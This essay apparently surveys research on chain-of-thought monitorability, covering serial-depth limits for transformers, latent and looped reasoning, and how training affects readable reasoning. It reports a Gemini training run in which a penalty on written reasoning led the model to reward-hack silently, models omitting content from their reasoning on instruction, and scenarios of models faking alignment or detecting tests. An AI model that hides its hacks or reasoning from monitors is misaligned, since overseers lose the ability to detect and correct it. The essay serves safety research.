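Older experiments give some idea of how much tools help. When Kambhampati's group connected GPT-4 to a program that checked its plans and reported the errors, its success on Blocksworld rose to 82% within 15 attempts. Checking a plan takes far fewer serial steps than finding one, so a model that guesses well can solve many problems with a reliable checker. On the disguised problems, where GPT-4 guessed badly, the checker raised its score only to about 10%.

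Tools can also take over serial work completely. A model that needs to apply SHA-1 500 times can write a few lines of code and have a computer run all 40,000 rounds. An agent can use files to record what it has already done, so it doesn't have to remember.

### Why long plans should leave a trace

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases a safety argument on the fact that long serial computations have to pass through the model's written reasoning. If a harmful plan is hard enough to need such a computation, a person or program reading the reasoning has a chance to notice the plan.

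This conclusion is limited because, as Korbak and colleagues point out, nothing guarantees that we can understand the written reasoning. But current models are first trained to predict human writing, so the words in their reasoning mostly have their usual meanings.

Tools complicate the argument slightly because they let a model run computations outside its written reasoning. The 40,000 intermediate results of the SHA-1 program never appear in the model's reasoning, but anyone can read the program and run it again. To follow the whole computation, a reader therefore has to look at the agent's code and files as well as its reasoning.

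### Counting the steps a model can take unseen

How many steps are "enough" depends on how many fit between one token and the next. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, work out an upper limit. Counting layers is too crude, because one layer may do much more than another, so they break the network into elementary operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for instance by adding them, or applies a simple function to one number. The depth of a network that computes the function *f* is then

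Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (the longest path through C)

where *C* can be any circuit that computes *f* with a number of gates at most polynomial in the number of weights. Without the limit on size, a gigantic look-up table would make a network seem shallower than it really is.

For example, suppose a small network has one input, two layers of four units and one output. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer does four multiplications at once (one step), adds the products in pairs (two steps) and applies the function (one step). The output unit multiplies and adds in three steps, so the network's depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

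*Opaque serial depth* is the greatest depth between one readable point and the next. In an ordinary chatbot, every token counts as readable, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of a single pass. The table gives upper limits on this depth for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. *T* is the number of tokens in the text.

| Model | Upper limit on serial steps | At the longest text allowed |
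|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Longer texts hardly matter, since doubling the length adds only 20 steps even in the largest model. The number of layers matters much more.

The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so each layer accounts for roughly 190 of the 11,662 steps. Most of these steps add up long lists of numbers, so they shouldn't be counted as separate thoughts. If the model needed one layer for each corridor of the puzzle, it could trace about 60 corridors in a single pass, though it could trace many more with the doubling method. The 11,662-step limit still rules out computing 40,000 rounds of SHA-1 in a single pass of any Gemma 3 model, unless someone finds a shortcut.

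These are upper limits because nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network. A program by Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculates limits in seconds, but they are about 28% higher than those worked out by hand. They also applied it to a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and got 4,096 steps, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar amount of compute. They conclude that the mixture-of-experts design probably reduces depth, but their example also has only 28 layers, which may explain much of the difference.

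GPT-5.5's three-minute time horizon is a lower bound on what it can do without written reasoning, while a model's circuit depth is an upper bound on the steps it can take without writing them down. Nobody has a reliable way to convert one into the other.

### Loops, latent thoughts and hidden memory

All this assumes an ordinary transformer. Other designs can take many more steps between readable points, as the next table shows. *L* is the number of layers, *D* is the length of a hidden state, and *K* is the number of hidden states that a model feeds back to itself in place of tokens.

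| Design | How the limit on unseen steps grows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which passes a state from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Latent chain of thought | L × K × (log T + log D) |
| Lasting memory that stores hidden states | No limit |

If Gemma 3 27B could take 1,000 latent steps before it produced any text, its limit would rise from 11,662 to about 11.7 million. Memory stored in ordinary text files doesn't raise the limit, because people can read the files.

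Treating hidden states as unreadable, as the table does, is partly a matter of judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking whether a reader can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the states alone, and whether training pushed the states to resemble human writing. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a related measure that a developer can calculate before training, from the design and the intended use. A company could then rule out a design before spending money on it, but the measure ignores some later training choices that affect how readable the reasoning is.

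A looped transformer, which repeats some of its layers, falls between an ordinary transformer and one that uses latent thought. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built one with eight different layers. When it repeats the middle four 32 times, it is as deep as a 132-layer network, and the user can choose more repetitions when running it.

In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra would use this technique, called recurrent depth. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI replied that Astra's hidden serial depth was not much greater than GPT-4's. If so, loops alone probably don't explain Astra's 40-minute result. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), he and his colleagues report that models that predict text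 better also reason better without writing out their reasoning, and that some architectural changes help.

Two layers looped twice are no harder to oversee than four ordinary layers run once, but a developer can increase the number of loops without building a new network. Some looped designs might remove the limit by letting the early loops at one token read hidden states from the late loops at the previous token. Results could then return to the early loops without being written as words. The model would still have to print tokens to gain steps, but they could be any tokens.

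### Short plans and stored plans

The serial-steps argument does not rule out harmful acts that take little thought. Ward and colleagues think three minutes of unseen reasoning could be enough to decide whether to obey an instruction, whether a situation looks like a test, or which of several visible options to take. They doubt it is enough for a long-term strategy, such as pretending to share the developers' goals throughout training. If the trend they report continues, the horizon for unseen reasoning will reach about 25 minutes by 2030, and Astra may have already reached that on mathematics.

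A model may also rely on computation done during training. Shallow circuits probably can't work out a good policy for a complicated environment, but following a stored policy takes only one look-up. Training is a very long serial computation, because each change to the weights depends on the one before, and its results are available in every forward pass. Opaque serial depth excludes this computation, since it takes the weights as given and counts only the steps since the last readable token. A tendency such as "skip the tests when nobody seems to be checking" could have taken months to form and still need almost no computation to apply.

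But no network can store an answer for every situation, so an agent that needs many dependent steps to get past an unfamiliar obstacle must work something out when it meets that obstacle. The argument is therefore strongest for long plans in new circumstances and weakest for habits.

### Reasoning that leaves out the motive

Suppose a model solves the corridor puzzle by printing the fifteen rooms on the way back from the goal. It needs to print all of them, so a reader learns the whole route, but not why the model is heading for room 9. A goal is short compared with the route to it, and the model can retain it without serial steps, so the proofs don't show that the model has to write the goal down.

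In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well a reader could tell from a model's written reasoning whether someone had altered the prompt, which method the model had used, or what properties its answer would have. Most current models' reasoning revealed these things fairly well but not perfectly, and longer reasoning generally revealed more. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one in ability and reveal more in its reasoning, but it used more compute in total.

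Training can spoil this. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for *reward hacks* was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are answers that earn a high score without doing the task as intended, such as a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results.

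Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail on the run, which was small and not part of any product. By the end, words related to hacking had become 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions had become 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed about the same.

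If the signs of hacking are a fair guide to the number of hacks, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. The model had mostly learned to hack without mentioning it, which was possible because it didn't need to write about a hack to carry it out. The argument from serial steps doesn't rule out such hacks. The comparison makes the penalty the likely cause, but we can't tell from one small run how strong the effect would be in a large one.

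Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, similarly recommends that developers prefer not to train reasoning to "look nice".

Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can each make a model better at controlling what its reasoning contains. AISI told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models did this better than older ones, but still had difficulty doing it consistently when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words.
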